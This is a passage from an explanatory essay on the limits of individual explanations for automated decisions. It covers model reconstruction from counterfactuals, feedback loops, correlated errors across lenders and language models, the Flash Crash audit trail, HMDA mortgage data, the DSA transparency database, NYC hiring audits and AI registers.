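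Much of the research treats reconstruction as a threat to companies that want to keep their models secret. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) reconstructed models from gradients, which describe how a model's output would respond to a small change in each input. For a formula like the agency's, a single gradient gives all the weights. For one neural network that recognises handwritten digits, they needed 10 gradient queries to build a copy with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries without explanations.

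*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a method for copying decision trees exactly. The method starts with an invented case in the middle of all the possible cases and obtains its closest counterfactual. This reveals where the result changes, so the method divides the cases at that point and repeats the process in each part until each part has only one result. By the paper's formula, a tree with 12 dividing points needs at most 249 queries if the points are spread evenly over three input variables, but up to 8,191 if each point concerns a different variable. Exact copying is compatible with Günther and colleagues' theorem because the method uses counterfactuals that are guaranteed to be the closest. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) covers other types of model, including some neural networks, and analyses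 how the error in a copy depends on the number of counterfactuals.

An investigator may not need a complete copy of the formula. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that one truthful closest counterfactual is enough to tell whether a linear formula uses a particular fact, such as nationality, because it changes every fact that has a weight, in proportion to that weight, and leaves the others alone. For Ana, it would be about 0.14 fewer moves, 0.10 fewer months without payslips and 0.07 fewer earlier claims. An auditor would find this very useful, but it would make no sense in a letter to Ana, who needs to hear about one whole payslip.

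In most of these experiments, the investigators could also choose which cases to ask about. The charity only has letters from people who applied, were turned down and sent their letters in. It may have none about cases handled by the part of the model that matters, particularly if that part produces approvals. The methods also depend on honest answers. Yadav and colleagues note that if an organisation takes all its answers from a different model, an auditor who only asks questions can't detect it. They suggest that the organisation hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the questions instead.

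The table assumes that the charity has many refusal letters from the benefits agency, each with a date, a score, a cut-off and the main facts. The charity couldn't work out the refusal rate even from a perfect copy of the formula.

| What the charity wants to know | Can the letters show it? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agency changed its cut-off | Yes | Two letters from different dates |
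| How many points each fact adds | Yes, if the formula is simple | A few letters from people in different circumstances |
| Whether the stated facts fully determine the score | Sometimes | Two people with the same facts and different scores; finding none proves little |
| Whether one region has an unusually high refusal rate | Only with extra data | The region's share of all applicants, and a reasonable assumption about who sends in letters |
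| Whether the refusal rate has risen | Only with extra data | The number of applications and of refusals, or a random sample of all decisions |
| How often caseworkers override the model | Only with extra data | The model's recommendation and the final result in each case |
| Whether explanations of a complex model are accurate | Only with extra data | A large random sample that includes approvals, and often access to the model |
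| How many eligible people gave up before applying | No | A survey or other research, because these people received no decision |
| Why managers chose to look for false claims, and whether they could still withdraw the system | No | Evidence from the officials and about how the agency works |

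## What happens across systems and over time that no single explanation contains?

The charity could spot the lower cut-off because the benefits agency's letters stated it. Suppose the agency shortens its letters, so that each one gives the facts that raised the applicant's score and says that the score exceeded the cut-off, but not what the cut-off was. Every letter would still be true, but the charity could no longer tell from comparing them that the cut-off had changed.

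### A cut-off that moves one point at a time

Over the next two years, managers lower the cut-off from 70 to 62, one point each quarter. Each step has a modest reason, such as a tight budget. When the cut-off fell from 75 to 70, refusals rose by about 8,000 a year for each point. At the same rate, the eight steps raise refusals from 120,000 to 184,000 a year.

Ana gets her extra payslip, reapplies with a score of 66 and receives the benefit. Eighteen months later she renews her claim with the same facts on the form. The cut-off is now 64, and the agency refuses her. The letter correctly tells her that her score exceeded the cut-off, but not that the cut-off has dropped.

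Printing the cut-off in every letter would solve the problem in this example, but managers could get the same result without changing the cut-off. The agency's formula starts every applicant at 40 points. If managers raised that starting score to 48, Ana's 66 would become 74, and the agency would refuse the same people as if it had lowered the cut-off by eight points. Every letter would still give the cut-off as 70. A learned model can shift in a similar way each time its developers retrain it, even if nobody decided to be stricter.

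An update can also improve a system on average while introducing mistakes in cases it used to get right. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tracked commercial machine-learning services from 2020 to 2022, including an Amazon tool that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Between 2020 and 2021, the tool's score on a test of 12,000 texts rose by a net 303 correct answers. It corrected 78 texts that Amazon, Google and Baidu had all got wrong, but its new mistakes meant that all three now got another 78 wrong. If these had been benefit claims, the update would have left 78 people worse off, and an explanation of the new model's decision would not have shown them that the old model had got their case right.

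### When decisions produce the data

A system's decisions can shape the data it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crime where they patrol, and their findings go into the records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback between crime records and police deployment with an urn of red and black balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the city's only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour, while any crime in the other area goes unrecorded.

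Suppose the two areas have identical crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run share of patrols in area A is then equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 100 per cent. The first few crimes discovered largely determine that share, and the system never detects that the crime rates are the same.

If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 per cent chance in B, patrols in proportion to crime would go to A about 48 per cent of the time, but in the model A's share falls towards zero. The slightly higher rate in B adds black balls a little faster, so the officer goes to B more often, and the extra visits add black balls faster still.

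Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, A gets about 46 per cent of patrols if the system gives reports and police discoveries equal weight. A's share falls to 38 per cent if reports have 10 per cent of the weight, and to 9 per cent if they have 1 per cent. So the danger depends heavily on how much of the data comes from the police.

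The model is deliberately simple, and real software uses more than a count. But Ensign and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied the commercial PredPol algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with an estimate of drug use based on public health data. As discovered crimes went back into the records, the predictions moved far from that estimate, and the software kept choosing the same neighbourhoods. This too was a simulation, so it doesn't show how often real police forces have had the problem. Ensign and colleagues found that changing the model's input data can prevent the loop.

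If a resident of area B asks why there are so many patrols, the police could truthfully answer that the records show more crime there. That answer leaves out the crimes in area A that no officer was there to see. The benefits agency's data could have the same gap. If investigators check mainly high-scoring claims, and developers train the next model on what the investigators find, most false claims by low-scoring applicants never enter the data. The agency could then tell Ana, accurately, that it has found more false claims among people who move often.

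### Five lenders and one applicant

Some patterns arise across organisations at a single moment. Suppose a million people apply to the same five lenders, and each lender refuses 20 per cent of them. The number of people who can't borrow from any of the five depends on how far the refusals overlap.

| How the refusals overlap | Share refused by all five | People per million |
|---|---|---|
| Each lender's refusals are independent of the others' | 0.032% | 320 |
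| Each lender refuses half of one quarter of applicants and a tenth of the rest, but independently within each group | 0.78% | about 7,800 |
| All five refuse the same people | 20% | 200,000 |

The first figure is 0.2 to the fifth power. Each lender's refusal rate is the same in all three rows, so a regulator who inspected the lenders one at a time could find no difference between the rows. An applicant refused by all five lenders doesn't know whether she is one of 320 such people or one of 200,000, even if all five explanations are correct.

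Outcome homogenisation means that many decision-makers refuse the same people because their systems make similar errors or judgements. Overlapping refusals alone don't prove that this has happened. In the middle row, the quarter of applicants with more refusals may be less able to repay, in which case five careful lenders working independently would still refuse many of them.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the Toups study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that homogenisation can be wrong even when each individual decision is not. They begin with an employer who only interviews people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but they think it doesn't wrong applicants, because an employer doesn't owe it to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Discriminating by race or sex is wrong for other reasons.) Applicants without purple shoelaces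 can apply elsewhere.

A rejected job applicant can't just try another employer if they all use the same screening software. Creel and Hellman note that more than a third of the 100 largest US companies used one supplier, HireVue. They add that competing suppliers may train their systems on the same data and so learn the same accidental patterns. For example, if a shared set of loan records included only a few graduates of a certain college and they all happened to default, every lender that relied on those records might reject that college's graduates. Being shut out of most jobs or loans seriously harms a person's life, so Creel and Hellman conclude that it needs a justification. A rule based on an accident in the data has no justification, and increasing profits may not be a good enough one when the exclusion is nearly total.

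Many people will reject the first step because they think an arbitrary refusal wrongs someone even if it happens once. The rest of the argument holds without that step, and it also explains why fairness tests on one system can miss the harm. A system can have equal error rates for men and women and still make its errors about the same individuals as every other system.

### How similar are the mistakes?

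Toups and colleagues measured overlap by recording whether each of several systems got each case right. They call a case a systemic failure when every system gets it wrong, and they compare the number of systemic failures with the number expected if the systems failed independently. They used 11 test sets covering spoken commands, facial expressions and the tone of texts, with three commercial systems for each task.

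On one set of spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If their errors were independent, all three would be expected to fail on 2.7 per cent of the commands, but these systemic failures occurred on 12.9 per cent. All 11 sets had more systemic failures than independence would predict. When one system improved, cases that both of the others had got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10 per cent of its improvement.

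Some cases are harder than others, but difficulty alone would explain the results only if roughly a quarter of the cases were about three and a half times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues suspect that shared training data and components are also responsible, but they couldn't test this because so little is known about how the companies built their systems.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, give researchers far more systems to compare. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models in the first group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In the second group, the figures were 42 and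 13 per cent.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Outsiders can't always see why two models make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no public information connecting the two. They also found that when one model graded another, it tended to overrate less accurate models because it shared some of their mistakes. An agency that used a second model to check the first could have the same problem.

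Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They simulated employers who each interviewed their top 25 per cent of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 had used the same model, the figure would have been 75 per cent. These rates don't account for applicants who may have been unsuitable for the job.

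In another simulation, Kim and colleagues gave each of 30 employers one vacancy and let 60 applicants choose between offers. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better on average, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. That average leaves out the people who found no job, but there were 30 jobs to fill under every arrangement, so sharing a model changed who went without work, not how many people did. This is less reassuring for loans or benefits, because an employer that wrongly rejects one person hires another, whereas five lenders that make the same mistake may lend less.

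The models in the hiring experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar mistakes, the overlap will have grown. Concurrent work by Goel and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, also found more similar mistakes among more capable models.

### The Flash Crash

Systems can also cause harm by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, US shares temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Some fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

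At 2.32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. According to the official account, quoted in the *Journal of Finance* article *The Flash Crash*, an algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

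High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they accumulated about 3,300 and then sold about 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44. They also traded rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's algorithm responded only to volume. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000, even with no more real buyers.

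Each participant could have accurately explained its own actions. The fund was selling at its chosen rate, the high-frequency traders were reducing holdings that had grown too large, and other firms were holding back because the market looked dangerous. None of these explanations would have accounted for the crash, which depended on how the strategies affected one another. In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel. How much his orders mattered is still disputed.

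The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, had to work out what had happened. Their staff published preliminary findings after 12 days, but the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that they analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares and quotes for over 7,800 securities for the preliminary report alone.

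Regulators had plenty of data, but no single record of the whole market. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older arrangements, in which one system recorded orders for Nasdaq shares, another covered options, and brokers supplied other information only when regulators asked for it. To follow an order from one system to another, staff had to convert the records to the same format and find details that appeared in both. Without such details, staff might have to match the records by hand or be unable to match them at all.

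### A shared record and its price

In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains that the CAT tracks orders and trades across the US share and options markets so that regulators can follow activity from one venue to another. The exchanges reported that they had finished it in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. It still would not contain the fund's E-mini orders, because E-minis are futures.

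The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. One reason is the amount of trading. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court invalidated the funding plan in July 2025 after Citadel Securities and a trade group sued. The operator's budget, CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025), showed expenses of $156.4 million and no income, with the reserves running out around the end of September.

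The SEC has since cut the system back. The operators may now delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT and paying for it with money from Congress (Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026)). Firms would still have to report substantially the same trades. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)).

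The proposal also shows how hard it is to establish what happened first. Most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. If two firms' clocks were wrong in opposite directions, they could be 100 milliseconds apart, which is long enough to put fast trades in the wrong order.

Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and in January 2026 the SEC permanently ended the collection of personal details such as names and addresses. Regulators who need to know who placed an order must still use older systems.

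Anyone who wanted a similar record for the five lenders would face the same choice. Counting the people all five refuse requires matching people's records across all five sets of files, and a database that can do this can also be used to track people. A cheaper option is to send identical invented applications to every lender and compare the answers, much as Kim and colleagues did with CVs. This would measure how similar the lenders' decisions are without identifying anyone, but it wouldn't show how many real people all five had refused.

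### Don't human officials do the same?

Human officials also receive the same training, copy one another and become stricter over time. Dutch tax officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years without relying on a model. Police officers could easily create a feedback loop by patrolling wherever they made arrests the previous year.

Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. Both pairs tended to be right or wrong about the same images, the dermatologists more so than the models. For the darkest skin tones, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin tones 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. With only two dermatologists and two models,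 the study can't show how doctors and models compare in general, but it does show that the overall level of agreement doesn't reveal which patients are most affected by shared failures.

Automation may still make matters worse in some places. If a thousand caseworkers have slightly different habits, an applicant refused by one may do better with another, but a change to a formula affects every applicant on the same day. Whether automation makes matters worse in practice depends on how much the caseworkers differed before, since a strict rule book can make them all decide in the same way.

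Researchers could get better evidence by comparing people and machines on the same cases. To study shared errors, they could give the same loan applications to several human underwriters and several models, then check which group more often unanimously refused people who could have repaid, after allowing for each decision-maker's error rate. They could also study lenders before and after they adopted a common supplier, alongside similar lenders that hadn't. If automation was responsible, the number of people refused by every lender should rise by more than the lenders' individual refusal rates can explain.

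To check for drift, the agency could keep a fixed set of old applications and rerun them through the model after every update. It could also ask caseworkers to decide the same set each year, with the names changed so that they were less likely to recognize the cases. If the model's refusals rose faster than the caseworkers', automation would be the more likely cause. This test is much easier to run on a model than on people, so automation could make drift easier to detect, provided the agency kept the old model versions and applications.

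Detecting feedback requires a different check, because old records already reflect where officials chose to look. The agency would have to investigate some claims at random, both before and after it introduced the model, and see how far its usual findings differed from those of the random checks. The random checks from before the model are the most likely to be missing, and an agency can't do them after it has automated.

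## What have duties to publish system-wide information revealed?

The benefits agency could rerun its old applications to see whether it has become stricter. Outsiders can't do this unless the agency gives them its records, which it has little reason to do voluntarily. An aggregate transparency duty legally requires an agency to publish or hand over information about many decisions or a whole system, not just one case.

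US mortgage lenders have had to publish system-wide information since 1975. They must also give reasons to the applicants they refuse, so US mortgage lending offers a rare chance to compare the two kinds of disclosure about the same refusals.

### Two records of one refusal

If a lender refuses Rosa a mortgage, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires it to send her an adverse-action notice that either gives its principal reasons or tells her she can ask for them. Official guidance suggests listing no more than four reasons. If the lender used a credit report, another law entitles her to a free copy of the report so that she can dispute any mistakes.

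The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) also requires most lenders to report each application to the government. The record covers the applicant's race, sex and income, the loan amount, the area where the property is and the lender's decision. For a refusal, it gives up to four reasons, mostly from a standard list. HMDA therefore pools a short version of the reasons, much as the welfare charity tried to do with letters, but it includes approvals and doesn't depend on volunteers.

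In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, Martinez (2021) analysed these records for The Markup, a news site. Lenders gave credit history as a reason for 33 per cent of refusals of Black applicants and 21 per cent of refusals of White applicants. If Rosa's notice mentions her credit history, she can check her report for a debt that isn't hers, but she can't learn from the notice that lenders give this reason more often when they refuse Black applicants than when they refuse White applicants.

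Nobody collects the notices, so the mistakes they have exposed are scattered across individual files. The HMDA records have contributed to a public debate that has lasted for decades.

### The missing credit scores

In 1988 the Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that lenders in Atlanta made five times as many loans in White neighbourhoods as in Black ones, even to people with the same income. Lenders objected to later findings of this kind because the public data left out three things they consider: the applicant's debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and the credit score. The government began publishing the first two in 2019.

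Martinez tested whether the new information would make the racial gap disappear, using 2.4 million applications from 2019 for home-purchase loans without government insurance. After allowing for debt, income, loan size and other factors, the analysis found that Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be refused as White applicants, and Latino applicants 1.4 times as likely. It also identified 89 metropolitan areas with large gaps and named seven lenders that were at least twice as likely to refuse some groups.

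These figures are ratios of odds, which make the gap look slightly wider than it is. If lenders refuse 8 per cent of White applicants, the odds of refusal are 8 to 92. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a refusal rate of 13.5 per cent, about 1.7 times as high.

The lenders' trade associations replied that the analysis still lacked credit scores. Lenders report the scores, but the government withholds them from the public.

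Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential data to examine nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run all of them through automated underwriting systems, which recommend whether to approve a loan. They refused 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before the rates are rounded. Controlling for the software's recommendations reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and adding credit scores and other financial details reduced it to 2.

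So the lenders were right that the missing information mattered. Two points is much less than the 5.5 points implied by Martinez's ratio in the example above, although the two studies aren't directly comparable because Bhutta and colleagues included refinancing and government-backed loans.

Bhutta and colleagues argue that even 2 points overstates how differently lenders treat equally qualified applicants. The lenders that were strictest with White applicants tended to have the widest racial gaps, while the least strict had almost none. Among lenders of government-backed loans, the stricter ones also had fewer borrowers who fell behind on payments. This suggests that strict lenders apply tougher rules to everyone on matters the data don't cover, such as savings. This is good evidence about lenders in general, but it doesn't show that every lender treats equally qualified applicants alike.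 At least ten of the 100 largest had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more for some minority group.

A gap that credit scores explain is not necessarily fair. Bhutta and colleagues deliberately leave aside errors in credit records, discrimination earlier in people's lives, and lending rules that disadvantage a group without a good business reason.

The confidential data also include the software's recommendation alongside the final decision, which Ana's letter did not. Lenders were more likely to reject a minority applicant whom the software had approved than a similar White applicant, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it hadn't. For refusals that the data didn't explain, lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Such a reason in an adverse-action notice could be true even if the lender had helped other applicants complete their forms.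 Bhutta and colleagues found separate survey evidence that minority borrowers received poorer service.

The records also show some dependence on shared systems. Nearly 90 per cent of the applications that Bhutta and colleagues considered had gone through one of three underwriting systems. But the public file doesn't link applications made by the same person, so no one can use it to count the people refused by several lenders.

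### Privacy, delay and weaker enforcement

The government keeps some details out of the public file, including credit scores, property addresses, exact dates and the underwriting software's results (Federal Register, 2019). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which maintains the data, worries that people could identify applicants. The concern is reasonable, since US property sales are often public and someone could match them with mortgage records. But the CFPB could publish each large lender's racial gap, adjusted for credit scores, without releasing anyone's score. It has already published median scores by race.

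Lenders can also improve their figures without lending more fairly. Researchers and campaigners told Martinez that some lenders had delayed applications until the applicants withdrew, which kept those applications out of the refusal rate.

The CFPB still publishes the records, but it has given up an important use of them, which was to support disparate-impact claims. These claims challenge a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes them as a tool for finding unintended bias. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed such claims from the regulations under the ECOA. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already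 stopped using them in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The rule left adverse-action notices in place, and it can't change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. But a lender is very unlikely to state in a notice that it refused someone because of race. If regulators look only for direct evidence of intent, they have less reason to act on the patterns visible in HMDA data.

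NASCUS's *CFPB Updates* (2026) reports that the records for 2025 came out in March 2026 and cover about 4,768 lenders, down from more than 5,500 for 2019. The CFPB has been less willing to extend this kind of reporting to small-business loans. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, a 2026 rule covers fewer lenders, products and details than the 2023 version, which would have required lenders to report why they refused applications.

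### Billions of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than HMDA in one respect, by turning individual explanations into public records. When an online platform removes or restricts a post, an account or a product listing, it must send the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also submit it, without personal data, to a public database.

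In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. But this share is weak evidence about social media, because online marketplaces submit so many of the statements. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA*, a dashboard built from the database, shows that Google Shopping alone reports hundreds of millions of removed products a month.

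*Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) found that automated decisions were faster and that automation was strongly related to how many countries a restriction covered. It also noted that the database doesn't record the language of the content, which makes it hard to tell whether platforms moderate some languages worse than others.

Showing how platforms responded to a particular event is a more demanding test of the database. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, examined 1.58 billion statements from eight social media platforms around the 2024 European elections and found no clear change in moderation. The platforms may have changed nothing, or the statements may have been too vague to show a change. In the last 100 days of the study, platforms on average put about 41 per cent of their statements in a catch-all category for content outside the "scope"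 of the service.

The exception was a spike in LinkedIn's figures on 11 September 2024, when the platform removed comments it had labelled as election misinformation. The comments dated from about mid-July, between the parliamentary elections and the vote for the Commission's president. Shahi and colleagues could connect the removals to the elections only because LinkedIn had used a specific label.

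Some entries were plainly wrong. TikTok reported more than 12,000 decisions about content that, according to the dates it gave, nobody had posted yet.

Platforms must also publish periodic reports with their own totals, which give researchers something to check the database against. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025. These are the numbers of actions that platforms said they had taken on their own initiative against content that broke their rules:

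| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The figures in each row should match. X was the least consistent platform in an early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), and two years later its entries still didn't make sense. It submitted about 218,000 statements, almost all about synthetic media such as deepfakes, and claimed to have handled nearly all of them by hand on the day someone posted the content. X's separate report was among the best of the eight, so Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams produce the report and the database entries.

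Information about automation was also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. YouTube reported that its automated systems had a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' content. Recall is the share of rule-breaking material that a system catches, so either the systems miss nearly all of it or YouTube measured recall in an unusual way.

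Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Pinterest submitted about half a statement per user in its first submissions and two per user in late 2025. It may have become much stricter, or it may have changed what it counts.

Platforms must remove personal data and the entries don't identify the content, so researchers can't look at a deleted post and judge whether it broke the rules. The DSA lets approved researchers request more data directly from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues describe substantial obstacles to doing so.

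In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) studied 3.52 billion statements and concluded that the database fails to meet its own objectives, partly because of its design. Still, people outside YouTube can see that two accounts of the same decisions differ by nearly 30 million because both are public. Regulators can ask a platform to explain such a difference, which a user with only one statement of reasons could not do.

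### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures about hiring tools but gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation. Employers can't use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool, what it assesses, and how to request an alternative process.

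The main result of an audit is an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the highest share selected from any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. Employers must publish these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with the number of applicants in each group.

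The audits therefore include the denominator that the DSA database lacks. But they don't cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can sometimes rely on data from other companies that use the same tool, so the ratio may not describe its own hiring.

Few employers have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 without published audits may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether such an employer has no covered tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Companies with poor ratios have the most to gain from deciding that they are exempt, so the published audits probably aren't typical.

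DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while DCWP had found one. The Comptroller also criticised how the city handled complaints. Complaints would be hard to rely on even if they were handled well, because applicants may not know that a tool has assessed them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

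### Government registers

Some governments publish registers of the automated systems they use. These can at least name a system's data sources and the private companies behind it. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, argues that telling someone why an algorithm refused them benefits may reveal nothing about either.

Public bodies use the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to describe an algorithmic tool's purpose, data and supplier, and the role of human staff. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

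The Dutch government's register is larger, with several hundred entries by late 2024, but it is also incomplete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government bodies were using or testing 433 AI systems and had registered only 5 per cent of them. For about a third of the systems already in use, officials didn't know whether they worked as well as expected.

In December 2024, US federal agencies published inventories listing more than 1,700 uses of AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish theirs. A year earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found missing or inaccurate information in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories.

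New York City also lists its own agencies' algorithms each year. A spokesperson told Route Fifty that the March 2026 list contained a record number (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). But a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, so the list could have grown because agencies used more algorithms or because they reported them more honestly.

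Registers mostly show that a system exists and what officials intend it to do. A reader of the benefits agency's entry might learn that a model assesses risk and that caseworkers can change its recommendations, but not how often they do so.

A British case shows that such an entry can leave out how a model treats different groups. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had found "statistically significant" differences in how a fraud-detection model treated claimants of different ages and nationalities, among other groups. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the department's internal analysis through a freedom of information request. The department did not disclose which groups the model selected more often, arguing that fraudsters could use this information to game the system. That argument is weak for age and nationality, which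 a claimant can't easily change, although a criminal gang might recruit people from groups that the model selects less often.

A duty to publish can also become an excuse for less scrutiny. Hicks cites research by Ferry and Eckersley, who found that accountability in English local government weakened when a duty to publish datasets replaced formal audits. The datasets came with little context, and few residents had the time to analyse them.

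### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act will require both public registration and reports to regulators. Its main duties for high-risk uses, such as benefits decisions, depend on rules that the EU has postponed until December 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to enter them in an EU database, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. The entries will cover a system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its basic logic, but not how many people it rejects. The public won't see entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control.

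Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and how people will supervise the system. They must report the results to a regulator, and public authorities must include a summary in their database entries. This is closer to system-level justification than anything in the GDPR's right to an explanation, but citizens will see only the summary.

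Suppliers must then monitor how their systems perform for as long as the systems remain in use and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Of all the duties compared here, this one comes closest to addressing events like the Flash Crash, but the Act doesn't require suppliers to publish what they find. Regulators can demand documents and test results but must protect any trade secrets in them. This answers the suppliers' objection that competitors could copy them, but the public has to trust the regulator.

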